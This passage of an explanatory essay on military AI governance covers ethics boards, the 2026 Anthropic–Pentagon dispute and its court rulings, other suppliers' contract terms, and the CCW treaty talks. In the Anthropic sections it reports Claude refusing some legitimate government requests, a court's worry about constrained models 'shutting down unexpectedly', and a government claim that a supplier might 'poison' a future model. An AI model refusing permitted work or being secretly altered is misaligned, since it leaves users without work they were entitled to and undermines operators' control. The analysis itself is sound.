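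The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record the panel's meeting on 3 December 2025, its first since February and only its eleventh since the ministry set it up in 2021. If every meeting lasted 90 minutes, as this one did, members have met for less than 17 hours in nearly five years. The ministry had not confirmed who would chair the panel in future. Members asked to meet more often, and officials promised to draw up a schedule.

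The discussion was useful. Members warned that AI could leave a person few real opportunities to influence its output, and they wanted the ministry to build in ways for people to disagree with the machine. They also criticised the government's Strategic Defence Review, published six months earlier, for including too little about Britain's responsibility to shape the law on military AI. A panel that doesn't meet for ten months will often be commenting on decisions others have already made.

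### The Defense Innovation Board's principles

The United States got its principles for military AI from a board it had set up for another purpose. The Pentagon created the Defense Innovation Board in 2016 to bring in ideas from business. The aim, as quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Defense Innovation Board*, was to ensure American "technological and military dominance". The defence secretary appointed the members, who included the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and, at different times, the technology executive Eric Schmidt and the media owner Michael Bloomberg.

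The law on federal advisory committees required the board to meet in public unless it had a good reason not to, such as secrecy. Ferdinando's *Defense Innovation Board Approves Recommendations at Quarterly Meeting* describes an early meeting where members first met privately in the Pentagon, then voted on their recommendations in an open session nearby. Neither the French committee nor the British panel meets in public.

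Schmidt was then both chair of the board and executive chairman of Google's parent company. He had left that post at the parent company by the time the board wrote its AI principles, but Google had been an early contractor on Project Maven and he was still a large shareholder. People with expertise in AI often have a financial interest in it, which makes it hard to appoint experts who don't.

The board consulted AI experts and the public for 15 months and approved its principles in October 2019. Defence secretary Mark Esper adopted all five in February 2020. In his version:

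- **Responsible**: personnel exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- **Equitable**: the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable**: the relevant staff understand how the technology works, and its methods, data sources and design documents are open to audit.
- **Reliable**: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and staff test its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
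- **Governable**: people can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

Esper's lawyers and officials had softened the board's draft in places. They cut "outcomes" from the board's recommendation that people remain responsible for the outcomes of AI as well as its use. They also changed its recommendation that the Pentagon "avoid" unintended bias to "minimize". These are small edits, but losing "outcomes" matters if software kills the wrong people after its operators have followed every procedure.

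A group of outside advisers drafted the principles, and the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 then made them one of the conditions for approving an autonomous weapon, at least for weapons that go through the senior review.

Their position became much less secure in 2026. Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) points out that Hegseth's January AI strategy does not mention them. But Hegseth has not publicly revoked them, and the latest public text of the directive still refers to them. An official can still apply them, but may doubt that anyone senior will back her up.

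The board no longer exists in its old form. On 29 January 2026 the War Department (2026) announced that Hegseth had ordered its merger with the older Defense Science Board. He wanted to end an era of "indecisive overlapping groups", and the new Science, Technology, and Innovation Board was to begin once officials had formally established it. The encyclopedia entry *Science, Technology, and Innovation Board* quotes the tasks of its two subcommittees, which concern military dominance, commercial practice and faster innovation. Neither task mentions ethics. The fiscal 2027 defence bill would give the board a basis in law, which should make it harder for a later secretary to abolish, but would not by itself lead the board to consider ethics.

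A former senior defence official told Defense One that the new board should consider the ethics of AI along with all its other aspects. The official also complained that the board's members were all white and mostly men, which would hurt its credibility with the public. The Pentagon did not answer when Defense One asked whether the board would meet in public.

Hegseth's predecessor Lloyd Austin, a Democratic appointee, also treated these boards as disposable. In early 2021 he dismissed hundreds of advisory board members at once while he reviewed whether the Pentagon needed their boards. He had reason to act, because the outgoing administration had just filled several seats with political allies. But any board whose members serve at a secretary's pleasure can lose them the same way.

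### Google and Axon

Companies have appointed ethics boards too. These boards can review a product earlier than a ministry's board can, because engineers often design software before any armed force asks for it.

Google announced an outside council on AI in March 2019, a year after its employees protested against Project Maven. Its eight members included Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against James over her views on transgender people and immigrants, and others objected to Gibbens because of her links to military work. One member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

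The council never had a chance to restrain Google, so it is weak evidence about whether boards work. It does show that choosing members is hard. Supporters of boards want a range of moral views, and many Americans share James's, but a large part of Google's workforce thought appointing her discredited the whole project. Ministries avoid this problem mostly by appointing people few outsiders have heard of.

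Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras and sells mainly to police forces, is a much better test of ethics boards. Its board of 12 outside experts gave it advice that would cost it money. In 2019 the board said face recognition was unreliable and worked worse for some ethnic groups. It recommended against putting the technology on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to.

In 2022 Axon asked its ethics board about a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. The board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to put Taser drones in schools, which went far beyond the trial the board had rejected. Nine of the 12 board members resigned within days, and Smith paused the project as they were leaving.

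It is hard to know how much the resignations contributed, since the plan also drew public ridicule and alarm. Still, the members could do more damage by leaving than by voting, because they showed customers and journalists that people who had worked with Axon for years no longer trusted its judgment. But members can resign only once, and the company then loses its most independent advisers. Axon replaced the board with an advisory council. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that recognise faces, more than six years after the original board had advised against them.

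### Ethics as publicity

Critics argue that ethics boards improve an organisation's reputation without stopping it from doing anything. In 2019 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's group of 52 experts writing ethics guidelines for AI, called the group's process "ethics washing". He had helped to draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The list included lethal autonomous weapons and social scoring, in which a government rates citizens by their behaviour. By his account, members from industry objected to the term "red lines", and the final guidelines presented these uses only as "critical concerns".

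One test of the charge is whether a board has ever changed a decision that its sponsor wanted to make, and there are few examples. France had already renounced the weapons its committee rejected. The British ministry wrote its own principles and asked the panel to comment. The Defense Innovation Board recommended principles that the Pentagon had not yet committed to, but nobody has named an American weapon that they stopped or altered. The clearest case of restraint is Axon, which gave up face recognition for several years on its board's advice, but Axon is a company that sells to police rather than an army at war.

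The test may be somewhat unfair to government boards. If a committee's private questions lead an engineer to add a shutdown switch, outsiders will probably never hear about it. But ministries could get credit for such changes by publishing examples, and members of the British panel suggested in December 2025 that case studies should show how the ministry had applied its principles.

A board can also do harm if it makes people feel that someone else is watching. The British government calls its panel a "key component" of its commitment to responsible military AI, and a member of Parliament who reads this may not realise that the panel meets for 90 minutes at a time and has no role in approving weapons. The panel has told the ministry to present ethics as an "enabler" that allows faster progress. This is partly true, because soldiers are more likely to use software they have reason to trust,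 but a critic would expect a board that existed for publicity to say the same thing.

Some people who have worked on military AI think principles matter little either way. Another former official told Defense One that as long as the Pentagon's testing standards stay high, the policy around them is "window dressing", because bad software will not reach the troops in large numbers. This argument is persuasive for software that doesn't work, but it doesn't address the case of Walzer's bather, because a drone that reliably kills everyone in uniform would pass the tests.

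The best reply to the charge that ethics boards are just publicity is that people with power can adopt a board's advice, sometimes years later. One of Metzinger's red lines eventually became law in 2024, when the European Union's AI Act banned social scoring. His red line on autonomous weapons did not become law, because the act exempts military AI. In the United States, the rules on record-keeping and intervention in the Senate committee's 2026 draft closely resemble the "traceable" and "governable" principles of 2019, although no public evidence shows that the senators took them from there.

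## The case for limits set by the companies that supply the AI

An ethics board can usually only advise against a use of AI, but the company that makes the AI can refuse to sell it for that use. Supporters of supplier limits want companies to keep this power, because armed forces now depend on commercial models and the makers know best where those models fail.

The Pentagon buys its large language models from private companies, and Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new ones leaves his staff little time to find faults. These models can give wrong or skewed answers that nobody intended, and the danger grows when a model carries out tasks with little supervision. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Pentagon in a January 2026 email that the limits he proposed came from knowing how "these particular models behave", and that he was not second-guessing how it ran operations.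 The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes the email in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit Anthropic later filed.

The Pentagon has some knowledge of its own about Claude, Anthropic's model, because it and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests. A supplier may know that its model misjudges ambiguous reports, but it knows much less about how a headquarters would use the model's answers.

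### Contract terms, usage policies and refusals

The simplest limit is a contract term that forbids a use. If the customer breaks it, the company can complain, stop supplying the product or sue. But it has to find out first, which is hard on a classified network. Anthropic could not see what Pentagon staff asked Claude.

A usage policy lists the uses that a company forbids to a group of customers, who accept it as part of their contracts. Anthropic wrote a looser policy for defence work than for the public. By January 2026 the defence policy allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

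A company can also build refusals into the product by training the model to decline certain requests or by adding software that detects and blocks them. The commercial version of Claude has both. In 2025 it refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, had a much weaker safeguard. Its monitoring software gave each request a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

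Built-in refusals suit some limits better than others. A model can recognise a request for a nerve gas recipe from the words alone, but if an officer asks it to rank 200 radar stations, it can't tell from the request whether a person will check the list or a program will send a drone to each one. A limit on autonomous weapons therefore depends mostly on the contract, or on keeping the model off the weapon's computer.

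Anthropic's two limits also allowed a lot of military work. Claude could help staff choose targets in Maven, provided that a person ordered each strike. The surveillance limit protected only Americans.

Google's experience had already shown that one supplier's refusal might change little. In 2018, after several thousand employees signed a letter of protest, Google left Project Maven and promised not to build AI for weapons. Palantir took its place, and Google dropped the promise in 2025.

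### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Both limits applied throughout, and the Pentagon recorded no security concern about the company until March 2026.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address".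 That objection would remain until the law changed, even if a better model resolved the one to autonomous weapons.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, also complained that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the company would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

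Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a status that shuts a supplier out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private production, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

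The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and told his department to label it a supply-chain risk. He also barred all military contractors, suppliers and partners from doing any business with it. The Pentagon could keep using Claude for up to six months. When the war with Iran began on 28 February, Claude was still part of Maven.

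Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

### What each court decided

Anthropic needed two cases because Hegseth had labelled it under two laws. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, that one label rested on section 4713 of the federal procurement code and the other on section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review labels under section 4713. The trial court in San Francisco heard the challenge to everything else.

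| Measure | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products | San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | San Francisco | Lin struck it down |
| The section 3252 label | San Francisco | Lin struck it down |
| The section 4713 label | D.C. Circuit | Two of three judges upheld it |

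Lin ruled on 27 August. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that Congress had aimed it at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and not at a company openly insisting on its contract terms. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. But by the time of the ruling neither side disputed that the company could not alter or shut down a model it had delivered, and the government's lawyers argued instead that it might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many defence software suppliers could do the same.

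Hegseth had also failed to explain what milder measures he had considered, which section 3252 required him to do. The government conceded that no statute authorised his wider ban on contractors. Lin found that he and Trump had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising them. She also found that the company should have received notice and a chance to respond beforehand. But she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

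The D.C. Circuit ruled on 25 September, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority. Bot Mutiny reports that he read the 2018 law behind section 4713 to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but no bad motive is needed because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

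He replied to Anthropic's point that it had no remote switch by saying that the company shapes how each new version behaves through training, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions for ever. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, adds that the majority pointed to Claude's built-in restrictions, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority worried about constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

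Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she concluded that it too refers to deceptive and subversive acts, and that an "honest and upfront" restriction did not qualify. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* had reported that she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government".

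The two rulings are compatible in how they read the statutes. Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which is narrower than the 2018 law. A supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law without being a saboteur, so courts could reject the section 3252 label and uphold the other.

The courts disagree about why Hegseth acted. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason, while Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded the company only for rejecting an essential contract term. The timing supports Katsas, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished and was given the label days after it refused the term. But one of Michael's memos cites the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown, which supports Lin's finding and is hard to reconcile with Katsas's.

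### Since the September ruling

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the majority gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to the rehearing, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when his article appeared. Until it does, the section 4713 label stands and keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work on them.

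The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. These employees had a direct interest because their companies could receive the same label if they refused a Pentagon demand.

The government has meanwhile kept working with Anthropic. In April White House officials discussed collaborating on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Around the same time, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it, according to news reports Lin cites. These dealings make it harder to believe that officials feared sabotage, though they may have wanted the model badly enough to accept some risk.

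### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it shared Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and to AI directing autonomous weapons.

The contract language OpenAI published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit is much weaker than Anthropic's, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. If the directive permits a weapon, the clause probably does too. OpenAI said the contract tied the Pentagon to the rules in force at the time, which would offer some protection if the directive were later loosened. After criticism, it added a clause against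 intentional surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI relied more on technical arrangements. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and assign security-cleared employees to the work. Running the models only in the cloud would keep them out of many autonomous weapons, because a drone that has lost its data link can't use a model in a distant data centre. But a model in the cloud could still choose targets for simpler drones. Amodei reportedly wrote to his staff that the arrangement was "safety theater", but OpenAI had just won the business his company lost.

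Google's terms are known mainly from press reports in April 2026. The reports describe a contract that allows any lawful government purpose but says the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operations and requires it to adjust its safety filters when the government asks. If so, the restriction is closer to a request than a binding limit. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, reportedly accepted "all lawful use" for classified work before the break and has announced no exceptions of its own.

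American law has few rules on how much a weapon may decide for itself. A company that accepts "lawful" as the condition for using its AI is therefore relying on Congress and the Pentagon to write adequate rules later. That may be right, since setting those rules is their job, but the company gives up its main source of influence before they have done it.

### Whether a company should have a say in how a democracy fights

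Hegseth's main objection was that "unelected tech executives" should not decide how American forces fight. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made the point more carefully in a statement from its lawyer, Joel Thayer. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that it may become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

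Anthropic could reply that it never asked for a veto. Amodei publicly acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Similarly, a truck maker can decline to sell its trucks as troop carriers without taking command of the army.

This reply works well for a use that the company ruled out before the sale. The Pentagon knew about both limits when it bought Claude, and it could have bought something else. The reply is weaker once a war has started and officers have built their work around the product. Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is right, the offer was a mistake,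 even if well meant, because an officer facing incoming missiles should not have to wait for an executive to answer the phone. A fixed prohibition is less intrusive because commanders can plan around it.

The number of suppliers matters too. Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the Pentagon for long, since OpenAI was willing to step in the same day. If every leading company had refused, a handful of executives would in effect have set national policy. Supplier limits are therefore easiest to defend when the government can turn to another company, which is also when they have the least effect. Supporters could answer that Congress can overrule the companies by law, but a law forcing engineers to build something they think unsafe would be hard to enforce and might not produce a reliable weapon.

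Companies also can't be relied on to protect the public interest. They can drop a limit when it becomes expensive, as Google did, and voters cannot remove their executives. A company may exaggerate a danger to look responsible, or play one down to win a contract. Anthropic, however, stood to lose a lot by refusing, which is some evidence that it meant what it said. It estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

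The dispute may have had its largest effect in Congress, where it prompted the Coons and Reed bill. A company that publicly refuses to allow a use of AI can alert legislators who had not considered it, and they can then decide whether to forbid it. This argument for supplier limits is weaker because the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes public refusal so risky. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

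### Making suppliers replaceable

Some people draw the opposite lesson, that states should not depend on a supplier's choices at all. Wei and Shu (2026) argue in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that a state can lose control even with a person in the loop, if a company's model determines which options that person sees. They say this can happen without ill will. A supplier may build refusals into the model, change its behaviour in an update or withdraw the service, and officers may gradually adapt their expectations to what the model will do.

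Wei and Shu's remedy is to put state-owned software between the model and the people who act on its output. It would send each task to one of several models, convert the answers into a common format, apply the state's own restrictions and keep the records. No model could set off an attack by itself. Staff could replace one supplier's model with another's, or go back to an older version. Wei and Shu propose that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

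This is sensible engineering, though the paper is conceptual and reports no trials. In practice, replacing a model means repeating the safety tests and retraining staff. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. The older version that officers return to may also be much less capable.

If the Pentagon could have changed models in a week, it would have had little reason to threaten Anthropic, because a refusal would have done it almost no harm. It could also have ignored the company's warning about autonomous weapons for the same reason. Wei and Shu want the state to control the rules on what a model refuses. This would protect commanders from an executive's whims but leave civilians dependent on the restrictions the state chose to write.

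## The case for an international treaty

If Congress ordered American forces to have a person approve every drone strike, Russian and Chinese forces could continue striking without such approval. National laws, ministry policies and company contracts each restrain only one side, and new leaders can often drop them. For example, Barack Obama restricted American use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. Supporters of a treaty want limits that bind rivals at the same time and survive a change of government.

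Supporters of a treaty include the ICRC, nearly 100 states and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. In 2023 the heads of the United Nations and the ICRC asked governments to agree on rules by 2026. They repeated the appeal in August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close" to a future in which such weapons could target people (Al-Monitor, 2026). Many supporters also object, on grounds of human dignity, to letting a machine decide to kill, but someone who doesn't share that objection could still want a treaty.

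Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, has described the rivalry over military AI as a "prisoner's dilemma", according to BTW Media. A country that keeps strict limits risks losing to one that doesn't, so each may loosen its limits even if both would prefer that neither did. A treaty could change this, but only if each side can verify that the other complies.

The ICRC also wants states to act early. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) cites the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed in 1995, before armies had used the weapons widely. The precedent is encouraging, but armies gave up little by accepting the ban because they had many other ways to stop an enemy soldier. They expect much more from autonomous weapons, and Ukraine's mass use of AI-guided drones suggests that there may be little time left to act early.

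### Banning some weapons and limiting the rest

Most supporters favour a two-part treaty that would prohibit the most dangerous autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects are too unpredictable and weapons that target people directly. For all others, it wants limits on the types of target, the situations in which they are used, the area and duration of their use, and the number of attacks. Since 2021 it has also asked that an operator supervise the weapon and be able to step in.

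The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for the ban on targeting people. The ban would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would reliably spare civilians, the wounded and soldiers trying to surrender. It also expects that police forces and criminals would eventually get hold of these weapons.

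The paper would further restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank remains a tank. Applied to a few examples, the ICRC's proposals would work roughly like this:

| Weapon | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles while an operator watches | Allowed, within limits |
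| A drone that searches a set area for tanks for one hour | Allowed, if its users can foresee and limit its effects |
| A drone that searches for civilian trucks carrying ammunition | Banned from choosing its own targets, though a pilot could select a truck |
| A drone that attacks anyone carrying a rifle | Banned |
| A weapon that keeps learning after launch, so that nobody can foresee what it will attack | Banned |

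The rule on trucks would put armies that follow it at a real military disadvantage. Armies often move supplies in civilian vehicles, and Ukraine sends AI-guided drones against Russian supply convoys. The proposals would also not cover Lavender and Maven as long as a person approves each target, although these programs influence far more attacks than most autonomous weapons do.

### The experts' text

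CCW members have held expert meetings on autonomous weapons since 2014, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Kahn (2021) reported in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* that many states wanted a ban at the 2021 review conference, but that the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel were among those opposed. From 2024 the CCW's group of experts had the more modest task of writing "elements of an instrument", meaning clauses that states could later turn into a treaty or something weaker.

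The group's final report of September 2026 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". The combination must be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The word "capable" makes this stricter than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which depends on how a weapon is intended to work. A drone that could select tanks to attack on its own would meet the group's definition even if its operators had orders always to make the selection themselves.

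The phrase "operating together" is less clear. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the parts to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the new wording may cover loose networks, where one machine spots a target, a program checks it and another machine fires. The wording could then cover the command software that Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to regulate, but it could also force lawyers to review sensors that nobody thinks of as weapons. The group's chair said the change made no substantial difference, so states may have agreed on the wording without agreeing on what it covers.

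States weakened other parts of the text in the last days of the talks. The July draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the final version drops all four requirements, along with references to ethics and to weapons design and development. Without the references to development, a state could argue that it may build a weapon it would be forbidden to use. The final text still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and restricts weapons that cannot comply.

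Anonymous sources told *The Washington Post* that American and Russian diplomats led the rewriting behind closed doors in the final 15 hours, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026). The sources said that the two countries also removed a requirement for human review before an attack on a target that AI had selected. Each country brought about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions, but Human Rights Watch also says that both insisted on changes.

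Türkiye accepted the report only on the understanding that it set no new legal standards and was not a step towards a binding treaty, according to a United Nations transcript.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument"

Support for a treaty grew quickly before the review conference in Geneva. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate, 66 of them CCW members. By the middle of the conference, its count had reached 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist notes, however, that this includes states merely open to the idea. The CCW has 128 members, and any one of them can block a decision.

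Delegates arrived with two proposals to consider. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had suggested 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, leading to a draft protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days and a draft within a year. A protocol is a treaty attached to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), like the ban on blinding lasers, and it binds the states that join it.

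Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the week:

- **Monday 16 November:** Russia blocked the agenda. It had used a similar tactic in 2024, when it held up the rules of procedure to restrict observers, as Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reported.
- **Thursday evening:** Square brackets, which mark disputed text, surrounded the main parts of the proposal. Delegates had offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
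- **Friday afternoon:** A new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
- **Friday night:** This became a plain "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
- **Saturday, about 2:00:** The text was now to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
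- **Saturday, by 3:30:** "Elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference adopted the result just before 5:00, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays *The Guardian*'s reporting.

The verb "elaborate" probably matters less than the removal of "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Diplomats have used "elaborate" for treaties before. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced one. But the final mandate leaves open whether the text is to be binding, which "protocol" would have settled, and whether it has to forbid anything, which "prohibitions and restrictions" would have settled.

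Russia argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons, and its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms. According to Jurist, the mandate calls for the experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. States will then decide, again by consensus, so either country could still block a treaty after two more years of work.

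The experts have moved from writing elements of an instrument to writing the instrument itself. This is a small step, though the Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

### Summits, declarations and UN votes

Some governments hoped that voluntary commitments would be easier to agree on than a treaty. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023, where the United States and China both endorsed the closing statement. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the text but China did not. Neither country signed the text from the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, which according to SIPRI was moved from September 2025 to February 2026. That text, which was not binding, called for human control over AI, clear military command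 and thorough risk assessment, BTW Media reports.

In 2023 the United States also issued a voluntary Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It calls on governments to carry out legal reviews, train the people who use military AI, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses and ensure that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states endorsed it, but the United States has since suspended its work on the declaration, according to Just Security. A treaty is harder for a new administration to abandon than a declaration, which is part of the argument for having one.

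The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no state can veto its resolutions, but they do not bind states. In resolution 80/57, the Assembly called on CCW members to complete the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution that Løvold cites as a sign of broad support for international controls on AI weapons. Three weeks later, many of those countries were evidently not ready to ask for treaty negotiations.

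The United States supported an Assembly resolution on military AI in general in 2024, but the following year it voted with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against a similar one, which asked for a three-day discussion and a summary. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American objection that the later resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

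### Whether existing law is enough

The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, as Russia argues, but it also applied to landmines. Armies could not lawfully aim mines at civilians, and CCW rules required them to mark and fence many of their minefields. Soldiers still often left mines unmarked, and the mines killed farmers and children long after the wars had ended. In 1997, more than 120 states signed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, partly because it is much easier to tell whether an army has laid a mine than whether it took enough care.

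A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have the same advantage. Officers would no longer have to judge before each launch whether the software could distinguish a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, and engineers would know at the design stage what they were not allowed to build.

Such a ban would also forbid some attacks that endanger no civilians, like one on soldiers crossing an empty desert. If software became better than soldiers at recognising civilians, as Ronald Arkin hoped, the ban could lead to more civilian deaths. States could amend the treaty in that case, but they would need convincing test results, which armed forces do not currently publish.

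The cuts of September 2026 strengthen Russia's argument. A treaty that only restated the law of war would change very little.

### Whether anyone could check

Inspectors can count missiles or measure a stock of nerve gas, but it would be harder for them to verify that a drone waits for a pilot's approval before it attacks. A drone that doesn't wait may be physically identical, and a technician could change the setting minutes after the inspectors left. Governments are also unlikely to show foreign inspectors their targeting software, since an enemy who knew how it recognised tanks could learn to fool it.

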